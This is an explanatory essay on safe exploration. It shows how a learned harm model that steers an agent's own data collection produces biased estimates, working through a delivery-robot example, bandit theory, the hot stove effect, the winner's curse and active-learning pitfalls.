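# Can an Agent Trust Its Own Learned Harm Model When That Model Steers Its Exploration?

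## How a harm model comes to choose its own data

Safe exploration is the machine learning problem of how an agent can learn by trying things when some of the things it might try do harm. An agent is any system that acts, observes what follows and adjusts how it acts. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on current information but that teach the agent something about its environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early statement of the problem for modern machine learning. It describes a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper cites an already sizable literature and notes that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous actions, because they choose actions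 at random or treat untried ones as promising.

Engineers can prevent some dangers with hand-written rules. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot helicopter can be programmed to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Otherwise, the agent needs a harm model, a learned function that estimates the probability or amount of harm from an action in a given situation. The agent can then explore while avoiding actions the model rates as dangerous. But the model learns from the agent's experience, so by determining which actions the agent avoids, it also determines what data it will learn from.

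### One turn of the loop

An imaginary delivery robot carries groceries across a city. Its harm model uses map and camera data about a street to estimate the probability of a collision on one trip along it. The company that runs the robot forbids it to use any street that the model rates above 1 in 500.

A customer orders from an address that the robot can reach by Park Road or by Harbour Street. The model estimates the risk of harm at 1 in 1,000 on Park Road and 1 in 100 on Harbour Street. The Harbour Street estimate is higher because the robot scraped a bollard there on one of its first few trips. That was bad luck, and the true risk there is also 1 in 1,000. The robot takes Park Road and arrives without incident, and the trip adds one line to the log for Park Road. Overnight the company retrains the model on the whole log. The estimate for Park Road falls a little, the estimate for Harbour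 Street stays roughly where it was, and the next morning the robot takes Park Road again.

The harm model determines which actions the agent tries, and the model is then retrained on the results of those actions, which creates a feedback loop. Statisticians call the resulting log adaptive data, meaning that earlier results influenced what the agent sampled later. Most textbook statistics assumes that earlier observations have no effect on what is sampled later.

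Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built such a loop into a small quadrotor and a radio-controlled car. The quadrotor's neural network takes in a 16-by-16-pixel camera image and a planned sequence of velocity commands, and outputs a probability of collision. At every time step, a planner compares 190 possible straight-line flights at various angles and speeds. It scores each one by how far it departs from the task, plus the collision estimate multiplied by a penalty that grows with the square of the speed. The quadrotor carries out the first step of the flight with the lowest score, then plans again. After each batch of flights, the network retrains on all the data collected so far before the next batch begins.

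This kind of loop can also help the agent. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes an agent that may collect data only inside the zone its model certifies as safe. More data make the model more accurate, which lets it certify a larger zone, where the agent can collect data that were previously out of reach. How the model handles streets with little or no data determines whether a loop expands the agent's knowledge or keeps the agent on Park Road.

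### Uncertainty about the model and chance in the world

Part of the risk on any street is chance, such as whether a cyclist swerves, and no amount of data will make that predictable. Model uncertainty is the part that more data could reduce. A single probability does not show how much of it there is, because an estimate of 1 in 1,000 may be based on ten thousand trips or on a guess from the map.

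Kahn and colleagues estimate model uncertainty by training several networks, each on a different random resample of the same data, and by switching off random units in each network. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where data are scarce. Let $f$ be a network's raw output and $L(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ the function that turns it into a probability. Their cautious estimate of collision risk is

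$$\tilde{P} = L\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\right)$$

where the average and the variance run across the networks and $\lambda$ is a number the engineer picks. They add the uncertainty before converting to a probability because $L$ is nearly flat at its ends. Networks that disagree strongly about a very low risk would otherwise all output something close to zero, and the disagreement would vanish.

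Suppose the delivery robot has never visited Canal Street, and the networks' average raw output is −7 both there and on Park Road, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 1,100. On Park Road the networks' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, so with $\lambda = 1$ the formula gives a cautious estimate of about 1 in 900. On Canal Street the standard deviation is 2, and the cautious estimate is about 1 in 150. With a limit of 1 in 500, the robot uses Park Road. It avoids Canal Street only because it lacks data there, and by staying away it never collects any. Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot whose uncertainty estimates are too pessimistic will be "perpetually scared", and that one whose estimates are too optimistic may fail catastrophically.

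The cautious estimate looks like an upper limit on risk, but it has no guarantee about how often the true risk exceeds it. A confidence bound has that guarantee, because it is computed so that the true value stays within it with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Suppose a robot makes 300 trips down a street without a collision. If every trip carries the same independent collision risk $p$, the chance of no collisions is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1%. So about 1% is an upper bound at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the number of trips was fixed in advance and that future trips will resemble past ones. Both assumptions are doubtful when an agent looks at its results each night to choose the next day's streets.

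### Why a good record on past data is weak evidence

Before trusting the harm model, the company will probably check it against the log. Suppose the log holds 100,000 trips on streets where the model put the collision risk at 1 in 1,000 per trip, and about 100 of those trips ended in a collision. The model is then well calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities agree with the observed frequencies over a specified set of cases.

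Canal Street doesn't affect that check, because the log contains no trips there. The model would get the same score whether it rated the street at 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. The company can use the log to test whether harm follows a rating of $p$ with frequency $p$ when the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, picks the actions. But it needs to know whether the same holds when the new policy, $\pi_{\text{new}}$, picks them. The first doesn't imply the second if $\pi_{\text{new}}$ takes actions that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ never took. A longer log of the same kind would only make the measurement of Park Road more precise.

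Some logs contain no harm. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes how people operating robots remotely may stop recording or step in when a collision is imminent, leaving only safe trajectories in the dataset. A model that output zero risk for every action would be perfectly calibrated on such a dataset. In the quadrotor experiments, a human pilot also took over when a crash was imminent, but the algorithm avoided this problem by counting each takeover as a collision.

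Unlike a list of streets, a neural network generalizes, so experience on Park Road carries information about other streets that look like it. Robots that walk or drive off-road depend on this. *FLINT* (2026) explains in its survey of such systems that many of them treat ground the robot has already crossed as passable, and that one, Wild Visual Navigation, extends that label to ground that looks similar. But *TACOS* (2026) points out that similar-looking natural terrain may not bear weight equally well, and its own method keeps labels only where the robot's feet touched down.

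So the reply is right, and it moves the question of trust rather than answering it. An estimate for an untried action is only as good as the assumed similarity between that action and the tried ones. There is no way to do without some such assumption. Yang and colleagues prove that an agent can't enlarge its maximum certified zone unless data from inside the zone say something about what lies outside, which requires the environment to be continuous in some sense. (They call a model "well-calibrated" if the true outcome always lies within the set of outcomes the model allows, for every situation and action. That is a much stronger property than calibration as defined here, and a log of past trips can't establish it.)

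There may be no sign when the similarity fails. Amodei and colleagues warned that safety checks that rely on trained systems may fail silently when real-world data differ enough from the training data. Their example, "does my visual system believe this route is clear?", is nearly the same as the delivery robot's harm model.

### False alarms and missed dangers

The harm model can rate an action as more harmful than it is (a false alarm), as with Harbour Street, or as less harmful than it is (a missed danger). Suppose Mill Lane has a true collision risk of 1 in 200 and the model rates it at 1 in 2,000.

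On an ordinary test set, with cases chosen by someone else, both errors would eventually show up in the same way. But when the robot's own model chooses the cases, the false alarm can last indefinitely, because the robot avoids Harbour Street and so makes no trips that could correct the estimate. Psychologists and organization theorists call this the hot stove effect, a term from a 2001 paper by Jerker Denrell and James March. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) explains it in terms of payoffs: a learner rarely returns to an option it underrates, so that error persists, but it keeps sampling an option it overrates and discovers the mistake. For harm the sign is reversed, so overestimates persist. Similarly, if customers avoid products with poor reviews, few new buyers can contradict an unfair review. The bias remains even if the learner only samples the option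 less often, rather than avoiding it completely.

The model's estimate for Mill Lane does get corrected, because the robot keeps using the street. But the correction comes from collisions, and it may take a while. At a risk of 1 in 200 per trip, there is more than a one in three chance that the first 200 trips all go well, and each of those trips slightly lowers the model's estimate of the risk. *CATNAV* (2026) raises the same problem for off-road robots that must touch the terrain to label it, because getting the label in hazardous places can itself be dangerous. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) treats irreparable errors as the central concern. After such an error, the data that would correct the model arrive too late to be of use.

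The two errors can also make each other worse, because avoiding one action means doing something else. If the robot wrongly refuses Harbour Street, which is safe, and the next-best route runs along Mill Lane, which is dangerous, the false alarm makes it use Mill Lane more often.

An agent can sometimes correct its harm model without suffering serious harm. Kahn and colleagues accept that a robot must experience collisions to learn to avoid them, so they have it collide at low speed. This approach depends on the robot being able to learn the same lesson from a mild version of the harm as from a severe one, and to control which of the two occurs.

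Neither condition held in an accident in Tallinn on October 26, 2026. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for disorienting the sensors, according to Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (2026). The Machine Record, an incident register, notes that the company then routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. People at the company made that decision, and none of these reports suggests that a learned collision model had chosen the route. Still, the sequence matters here, because injuries revealed a danger and the company responded by avoiding the junction, which stops new observations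 from it. A harm model can also learn only from harm that somebody records. The radio-controlled car in the 2017 experiments detected collisions with switches on its front, which would have missed the injuries inside the bus.

### Three questions to ask of any harm model

The harm estimate needs to be right for the actions the agent will take next. A good average over past trips doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may be about to turn down Canal Street, where the estimate could be wrong. Staying within its own limits doesn't guarantee it either. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that satisfying a cost condition inside a model does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly. A robot may keep its estimated risk within the limit of 1 in 500 on every trip while the real risk on Mill Lane is 1 in 200.

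When an agent chooses its own data, an upper bound on harm has to hold across the whole sequence of steps. Many methods limit only the expected cost, an average over many runs, and *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that such limits can still permit individual violations. Safe exploration in the strict sense used by Yang and colleagues requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. This is hard to guarantee because each new bound is another chance to be wrong. If a company computes twenty bounds from twenty independent datasets, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64%. Nightly bounds computed from one growing log share data, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has a theorem that covers the whole sequence. Under its assumptions, the algorithm satisfies the safety constraint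 with probability $1-\delta$ for every episode, where $\delta$ is a small error rate.

An agent can be safe at every step and still never discover the errors in its harm model, because the data it gathers may not expose them. A robot that never leaves its depot hits nobody and satisfies any bound on collisions, but it also never corrects its mistaken estimate of the danger on Harbour Street. Testing that estimate freely may not be safe. Even a model that is accurate today can become wrong, because streets change. If a school opens on Park Road, data from ten thousand earlier uneventful trips no longer describe the street as it is. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore calls for checking cost estimates, uncertainty bounds and return paths against current physical conditions before a robot explores further. If no available trial passes that check, exploration has to pause, and any correction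 must then come from a source other than the robot's own trials.

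## Bandit trials: how adaptive sampling biases harm estimates

The delivery robot's mistake about Harbour Street began with bad luck on an early trip and lasted because the robot stopped going there. The average size and direction of such errors are hard to calculate for a neural network that reads camera images, but statisticians can calculate them for a much simpler learner that chooses from a short list of actions and keeps a separate average for each.

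That learner faces a multi-armed bandit problem. There are $K$ actions, called arms. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks one arm and sees a result only from that arm, drawn at random from the arm's fixed distribution. Most bandit research studies how to collect the most reward, and measures failure by regret, the expected reward lost compared with always picking the best arm. For a harm model, it matters more whether the learner's averages are right at the end. If a safe result counts as 1 and a harmful one as 0, an arm's average is its observed safety rate, and its estimated harm is one minus that rate.

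### Why the averages lean toward harm

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the arms' averages are biased downward whenever the rule for picking arms meets two conditions. The first, Exploit, applies to any two histories that have the same number of trials of arm $k$ and differ only in $k$'s results. If the rule picks $k$ in the history where its average is lower, it must also pick $k$ in the history where its average is higher. The second, Independence of Irrelevant Options, requires that when the rule does not pick $k$, its choice among the other arms depends only on those arms' results.

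Under both conditions, for every arm $k$ and any number of rounds $T$ fixed in advance,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar{X}^{(k)}_T\right] \le \mu_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the arm's true mean and $\bar{X}^{(k)}_T$ its average after $T$ rounds. The two sides are equal only if the number of trials of $k$ doesn't depend on $k$'s own results. With two arms, Exploit alone is enough. Since harm is one minus safety, the theorem implies that the estimated harm of each action is, on average, at or above its true harm.

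These conditions are mild. Any rule that gives each arm a score that rises with its average, and then picks the top score, satisfies both. Examples are the greedy rule, which picks the best average so far, upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, which add a bonus for arms with few trials, and a cautious rule that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. A robot that takes the shortest street whose estimated risk is below a limit also satisfies both conditions, provided it keeps a separate average for each street. A neural network doesn't quite meet them, because a bad trip on Harbour Street also shifts its estimates for other streets and so can change which of them the robot picks. The theorem therefore applies to a simplified harm model, although the mechanism behind it doesn't depend on separate averages.

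The bias comes from the same asymmetry as the hot stove effect. If an arm's early average is too low by chance, the rule picks that arm less often and the average mostly stays too low, whereas new results correct an early average that is too high.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that makes this exact. Let $N$ be the number of trials of an arm and $\hat\mu$ its average, so that the sum of its results is $\hat\mu N$. Each trial adds $\mu$ on average, whatever made the learner choose it, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu N] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[N]$. Rearranging gives

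$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

If higher averages tend to come with more trials, the covariance between the two is positive and the average is biased downward. Fixing the number of trials in advance makes both the covariance and the bias zero.

The effect shows up in single runs as well as in expectation. Nie and colleagues simulated five arms for 100 rounds, 10,000 times. Under the greedy rule, in 8% of runs all five averages ended below their true means, and in 2% of runs none did. If each average were equally likely to be high or low, independently of the others, both figures would be about 3%.

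### Three trials on two ramps

The smallest case that shows the bias has three trials, and Nie and colleagues give formulas for it. Suppose the delivery robot can leave its depot by ramp A or ramp B, and either ramp sometimes jolts the load hard enough to break something. A trip is safe with probability $m_1$ on ramp A and $m_2$ on ramp B. The robot tries each ramp once, then uses the ramp with the better result for the third trip. If the results tie, it uses A.

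If ramp A always got a second trial, its average would be right in expectation. It misses the second trial in only one case, when the first trip on A causes harm and the first trip on B does not. This has probability $(1-m_1)m_2$. A's average then stays at 0, whereas a second trial would have raised it to $m_1/2$ on average. So the bias is

$$\text{bias}_A = -(1-m_1)\,m_2\cdot\frac{m_1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2$$

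Ramp B gets a second trial only in that same case. Its average is then 1, and the extra trial lowers it by $(1-m_2)/2$ in expectation, so $\text{bias}_B = -\tfrac{1}{2}m_2(1-m_2)(1-m_1)$.

Suppose both ramps are safe 90% of the time. Then $\text{bias}_A = -0.0405$, and the robot's estimate of harm averages 14.05% for ramp A and 10.45% for ramp B, when the true rate for both is 10%. The whole excess for A comes from the 9% of runs in which A's first trial goes wrong and B's doesn't. In those runs the robot stops trying A while its estimate of A's harm is 100%. One more trial would have lowered that estimate to 55% on average, a drop of 45 points, and 9% of 45 points is 4.05 points.

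The bias can be much smaller over a long run than over three trials if the learner keeps exploring. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derived the leading term of the bias for a family of rules that includes UCB1, which picks the arm with the largest value of $\bar{x} + \sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $n$ is the arm's number of trials so far and $t$ the round. The bias matters most for arms that tie for best. For two equally good arms that are both safe 90% of the time, their formula gives a bias of about 8% of a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) after 1,000 rounds. After a million rounds it is still about 6%, because the ratio shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. A single best arm has far less bias, and for a clearly worse arm the small number of trials is a bigger problem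 than the bias.

UCB1 gets this accuracy by returning to arms that look bad. By the same analysis, over $T$ rounds it tries an arm that is $\Delta$ worse than the best about $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ times. If ramp B broke something on 20% of trips and ramp A on 10%, the robot would still use ramp B about 2,800 times in a million trips, causing about 280 extra breakages. That might be acceptable for eggs, but not for injuries. The greedy rule avoids these extra breakages, but its estimates remain biased. In two-arm simulations by Nie and colleagues, where single results had a standard deviation of 1, the greedy rule's bias was still −0.2 after 1,000 rounds.

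### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the same asymmetry to explain why people and organizations seem to dislike risk and change. A learner that repeats what has worked ends up biased against risky and novel alternatives, even if it isn't risk-averse. Similarly, a harm model tends to raise false alarms about actions that have highly variable results or have rarely been tried.

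Denrell's 2024 generalization puts a number on the bias when the learner cuts back on an alternative without dropping it. A learner takes $k$ results from an alternative whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. It takes $h$ more if their average is above a cutoff $c$, and $l$ more if it is not. The average of everything it has seen then has the expected value

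$$-\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $k=2$, $h=10$, $l=1$, $c=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the bias is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below the true value of zero. The bias is negative because learners who start badly take fewer further results, so their early bad luck is averaged out less. A learner whose first two results average +1 takes ten more, with an expected value of zero, and ends near 2/12, or 0.17. One whose first two average −1 takes only one more and ends near −2/3. With $c=0$, the bias is proportional to $\sigma$, so it is five times as large when $\sigma=5$.

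The sign of the bias depends on which results lead to more sampling. If the learner samples more after a bad start, $h$ is smaller than $l$ and the bias is positive. Swapping the two numbers in the example gives +0.141. A safety team could easily sample this way by running extra tests on streets that looked dangerous and approving those that looked fine. The extra tests would correct false alarms, but streets that looked safe only because of a lucky first test would keep their low harm estimates. On average, the team would underestimate harm. Anyone correcting a log for this bias therefore needs to know how its owner chose what to try.

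People make a related error even when outcomes don't depend on chance. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), 101 people played beekeepers who decided whether to harvest honey from each hive or avoid it. A quarter of the 16 bee varieties were dangerous, and a combination of two visible features identified them. One group saw outcomes only for the hives it harvested, while the other also learned what would have happened at the hives it avoided. In a later test, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group also estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2% in the second group, although this difference fell just short of conventional significance ($p = 0.055$).

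Each variety of bee always behaved the same way, so the mistake came from generalizing. People who had been stung tended to fix on one of the two features and avoid every bee that had it, including harmless ones. In the paper's computer simulations, the trap disappeared when the model received the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen hives, so the cause was which hives the feedback was about. A neural network that judges streets by their appearance is in a situation more like this one than like a bandit.

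Some software agents now learn by writing notes to themselves, and chance can also affect what they learn. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used 256 simulated office tasks, each with two tools whose long-run success rates were recorded. In the key runs, an agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model saw the lesson and the full record before choosing a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. A lucky success with the worse tool had no matching effect.

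The rate varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max named the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after such a failure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was also much smaller in tasks whose record stated that failures were independent. Nakayashiki tested only a single decision, so the experiment can't show whether the false alarm would have lasted. But each model had a complete record, so the false alarm arose before avoidance had removed any data. It depended on both the lesson and a report that the previous run had failed. When a model read the same lesson after a report of success, it named the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. Using one neutral instruction for lessons from both successes and failures, with the option of recommending no change, reduced the rate from 11.6% to 3.1%.

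### Bayesian learners are right on average and mostly wrong

A plain average does not show whether it came from two results or twelve. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a distribution of how good such actions tend to be, and adjusts it only as far as the evidence warrants. Denrell shows that this approach removes the bias in one sense but not in another.

Let $m$ be the mean of the prior, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the learner's beliefs about an action's value after the first and second periods. A learner that expected more data to lower its belief on average would already have lowered it. So $\mathbb{E}[b_2 \mid b_1] = b_1$, however many further trials $b_1$ leads the learner to take, and $\mathbb{E}[b_2] = \mathbb{E}[b_1] = m$. The beliefs are therefore correct on average over all the actions that the prior describes.

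Most individual learners still err on the low side. Denrell simulated learners with a normal prior centered on zero, using the same schedule of two trials followed by ten or one. When the variance of single results was five times that of the prior, 57.7% of the learners ended with a belief below zero, although only half of the true values were below zero. Learners who were pessimistic after two trials took only one more, and with so little evidence, their beliefs stayed close to the prior. Those who were optimistic took ten more, and some of their beliefs moved far above it. Many slightly negative beliefs thus balance a smaller number of strongly positive ones.

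A result that holds on average over every street the prior could describe is little help to a company with one robot and a handful of streets. A Bayesian belief about a particular action can be well off even when the sample size is fixed. In one of Denrell's examples, the true value is 5, the prior is centered on zero, and the belief after one observation averages only 2.5. In the same way, an unusually dangerous street would look more ordinary than it is until the robot had made enough trips. The result also holds only if the prior is correct. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the prior assumes, most of that error will be in the beliefs about the least-visited ones.

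### The action the agent chooses

The theorem of Nie and colleagues applies to an action specified before the trials begin. An agent instead uses its harm model to compare estimates and takes the action that looks safest. This introduces an error of the opposite sign, the winner's curse, in which an option chosen for its good estimate tends to be worse than that estimate.

Both errors appear in the two-ramp example. Suppose the robot adopts whichever ramp has the lower estimated harm after its three trials. The table gives the average estimates after each combination of first results, when both ramps truly cause harm on 10% of trips.

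| First trip on A, first trip on B | Probability | Estimated harm, A | Estimated harm, B | Estimated harm, adopted ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 81% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe, harm | 9% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Harm, safe | 9% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Harm, harm | 1% | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| Average over all runs | | 14.05% | 10.45% | 1.45% |

On average across runs, the robot overestimates the harm on ramp A and on ramp B, but it underestimates the harm on the ramp it adopts by a factor of about seven. This is possible because the robot adopts A in some runs and B in others. The average for ramp A includes the runs in which A looked very harmful, and in most of those runs the robot adopted B. A harm model can therefore overestimate the harm of almost every option while underestimating the harm of the option the agent chooses.

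Shin and colleagues call the title of the 2018 paper "unfortunately misleading for practitioners" because the net bias can go either way. They separate adaptive sampling, which lowers an arm's average, from two practices that raise it: stopping the experiment when results look good, and choosing which arm to report by its results. For lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best arm and stops when one arm has received most of the trials, they prove that the reported arm's average is always too high in expectation. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) extends the analysis to averages computed only if a particular event has occurred, and shows that this condition can reverse the sign of an arm's bias.

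With more actions to choose from, the curse gets worse. Take ten actions, each with a true harm rate of 10%, and give each of them 20 trials. A given action shows no harm at all with probability $0.9^{20}$, about 12%. The chance that at least one of the ten has a clean record is

$$1-\left(1-0.9^{20}\right)^{10} \approx 73\%$$

A cautious agent picks an action with no recorded harm if there is one. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 1.4%, a seventh of the true rate. This underestimate arises without adaptive sampling, since every action got the same number of trials. Caution doesn't protect the agent from it, because being cautious means picking the action with the lowest estimate.

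Confidence bounds have the same problem. Twenty clean trials of one action give an upper bound on its harm rate of about 14%, at 95% confidence. Suppose each of the ten actions has a true harm rate of 15%, so that this bound would be false. An action named in advance has about a 4% chance of a clean record after 20 trials. The chance that at least one of the ten has a clean record after 20 trials each is about 33%, and the agent will pick that action. A bound that ignores this selection therefore loses its guarantee for the action the agent takes. The simplest repair is to compute each bound at 99.5% confidence, so that the ten error rates add up to at most 5%. This raises the bound from 20 clean trials to 23%. Some calibration methods correct for selection more efficiently.

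How much the winner's curse matters depends on what happens after the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several quantities that people may mean when they talk about correcting for it. Someone who will choose once and not reconsider should care about the bias and uncertainty in the estimate for the chosen option, while someone who will keep experimenting faces a different problem. Another goal is to limit regret relative to the best decision. An agent about to take an action that could injure people is making a one-time choice, at least for that action.

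### Harms too rare to see

Harm on one trip in ten is easy to detect, but the harms people worry about most are much rarer. If an action causes harm once in 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is $0.999^{300}$, or about 74%. A safe action would never cause harm, so 300 trials without harm barely help to tell the two apart.

The estimate is also wrong in the remaining 26% of cases, and always too high. The lowest nonzero estimate that 300 trials can give is 1 in 300, from a single harm, which is more than three times the true rate.

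Suppose the agent drops the action for good after its first harm, and otherwise stops at 300 trials. Its estimate of the harm rate then averages about 0.6%, six times the true rate. Most of that excess comes from the few runs in which the harm happens early. (Without the cap of 300, a formula from Shin and colleagues for trials that stop at the first event gives 0.69%.) But in 74% of runs the estimate is zero, so most agents underestimate the risk. Denrell's finding that most learners err on the pessimistic side doesn't carry over to this case, because it assumes symmetric distributions and the distribution of a rare harm is highly skewed.

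More trials would help, but putting a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on an action's harm rate takes 2,995 trials in a row without harm. Even an action with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause harm at least once in that many trials about a quarter of the time. An agent that compares many actions would need even more trials of each. If the harm is serious, the testing itself may do unacceptable damage.

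### What the corrections cost

The simplest way to get an unbiased estimate is to keep some data out of the learner's decisions. In the version Nie and colleagues test, the learner takes two results each time it picks an arm. The first goes into the history that guides later choices, and the second goes into a held-out set. The analyst estimates the arm's mean from the held-out set alone. Because held-out results don't affect how often the learner picks the arm, their average is unbiased.

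The drawback is that the estimate uses only half the data. In simulations of 8 to 40 rounds with the same total number of results, the held-out average had a mean squared error (which combines bias and scatter) 1% to 35% higher than that of the plain, biased average. Doubling the number of trials would restore the sample size, but in a study of harm it would also double the exposure. The held-out average is also no longer unbiased once the agent uses it to decide what to try next, because the held-out results then influence sampling like the rest of the data.

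Fresh trials can correct the winner's curse in the same way. After picking one of the ten actions, the agent could run 20 more trials of it and estimate its harm from those alone. If the true rate is 10%, these trials cause two more harms on average. A Bayesian agent would need no fresh trials, because its choice depends only on data already included in its posterior, but again this holds only if its prior is correct.

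The other correction that Nie and colleagues propose uses all the data and models the selection explicitly. Ordinary maximum likelihood looks for the parameters that make the observed results most probable. Their conditional version looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the results most probable given the sequence of arms that the rule picked. It maximizes

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\log h_{\theta_k}\!\left(X^{(k)}_i\right) + \sum_t \log \Pr\left[s_{t+1}\mid U_t\right] - \log Z(\theta)$$

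Here $h_{\theta_k}$ is the probability density of arm $k$'s results, $s_{t+1}$ is the arm the rule picked next, and $U_t$ holds the scores it based that pick on. The last term, $Z(\theta)$, makes the correction by measuring how probable that sequence of picks is under $\theta$. If the learner dropped an arm after one bad result, the method treats that result as less informative about the arm, because learners mostly drop arms after bad results.

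In the same short simulations, this method removed at least 82% of the bias and had a mean squared error 1% to 60% lower than the plain average's. Importance weighting also removes the bias, but it multiplied the error by 2.4 to 4. It does not work for rules that pick arms without randomness.

The conditional method has two requirements that matter a lot when the results can be harms. The analyst must know the exact rule that picked the arms, and the learner must add random noise to its scores, because otherwise the likelihood has sharp edges that make it very hard to maximize. The noise in the experiments was so large that, with two arms whose true means were 1 and 0.75, a greedy learner would pick the worse arm about 44% of the time once its averages had settled. Some of the improvement probably comes from these extra trials of the worse arm, and a robot that used the method would have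 to drive down some streets that its harm model rates as more harmful.

Wang and colleagues offer a correction for UCB-type rules with much less overhead, which adds a known quantity to the test statistic and needs no noise. It requires knowing how variable the results are and how many arms tie for best. It is accurate only over long runs in which the learner keeps returning to doubtful arms, which an agent that avoids harm is unlikely to do.

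Denrell and March found that the hot stove effect weakens when a learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, but that the same traits make it persist longer with alternatives that really are bad. A forgetful robot would eventually try Harbour Street again and find it safe, but it would also need more collisions before it gave up on Mill Lane.

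## Active learning: correcting for labels the learner chose

In active learning, a learner chooses examples for what it can learn from their labels, whereas the learners in the bandit trials chose actions mainly for their results. Unlabeled examples, such as photographs or documents, are usually plentiful, but labeling each one takes resources such as an expert's time. The learner trains on a few labeled examples, picks the next ones for the expert to label, retrains, and repeats until the budget runs out. The delivery robot has the same feedback loop, except that getting a label in active learning costs money rather than risking injury.

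The simplest popular rule is uncertainty sampling, where the learner requests a label for the example its current model is least sure of. With two classes, that is the example whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes examples on a line, where everything left of an unknown threshold is negative and everything right of it is positive. If random labeling would need a million labels to locate the threshold, binary search needs about 20. But binary search works only if a single threshold separates the two classes.

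### A cluster the learner never checks

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows what can happen when a learner doesn't correct for having chosen which labels it gets. Its example has four groups of points on a line. The points could stand for the crossings in the delivery robot's city, ordered by traffic speed. A safety engineer can visit a crossing and label it safe or dangerous. The model rates every crossing above a threshold speed as dangerous. Most slow crossings are safe, but a few are dangerous because parked trucks block the view.

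| Crossings, from slowest to fastest | Share of all crossings | True label | Uncertainty sampling ends with | Best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, clear view | 45% | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Slow, blocked view | 5% | Dangerous | Safe | Dangerous |
| Medium, lower half | 2.5% | Safe | Safe | Dangerous |
| Medium, upper half | 2.5% | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Fast | 45% | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |

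The learner starts with labels for a few randomly chosen crossings. If it starts with ten, there is a 35% chance that they all come from the two big groups at the ends. In that case, the threshold lands roughly halfway between those groups, among the medium crossings. The learner then queries the crossing nearest the threshold, which is a medium one, as is every crossing it queries after that. Its error rate stays at 5% however many more labels it gets, while the best threshold has an error rate of 2.5%.

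With danger on the right-hand side of the line, all of those errors are missed dangers, while the best threshold makes only false alarms. The learner also has no way to detect these errors, because its final threshold agrees with every label it requested and a check against its own log would show none. It is confident about the blocked-view crossings because they lie far from the threshold, although it has no labels from them.

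One remedy is to keep every threshold that fits the labels so far, instead of only the best one. Some of these thresholds classify the blocked-view crossings as safe and others as dangerous, so a learner that requests labels wherever the thresholds differ won't overlook the group, as Dasgupta notes. Dasgupta and Hsu instead propose sorting the examples into clusters, labeling random members of each, and moving on from a cluster only once its labels turn out nearly all the same.

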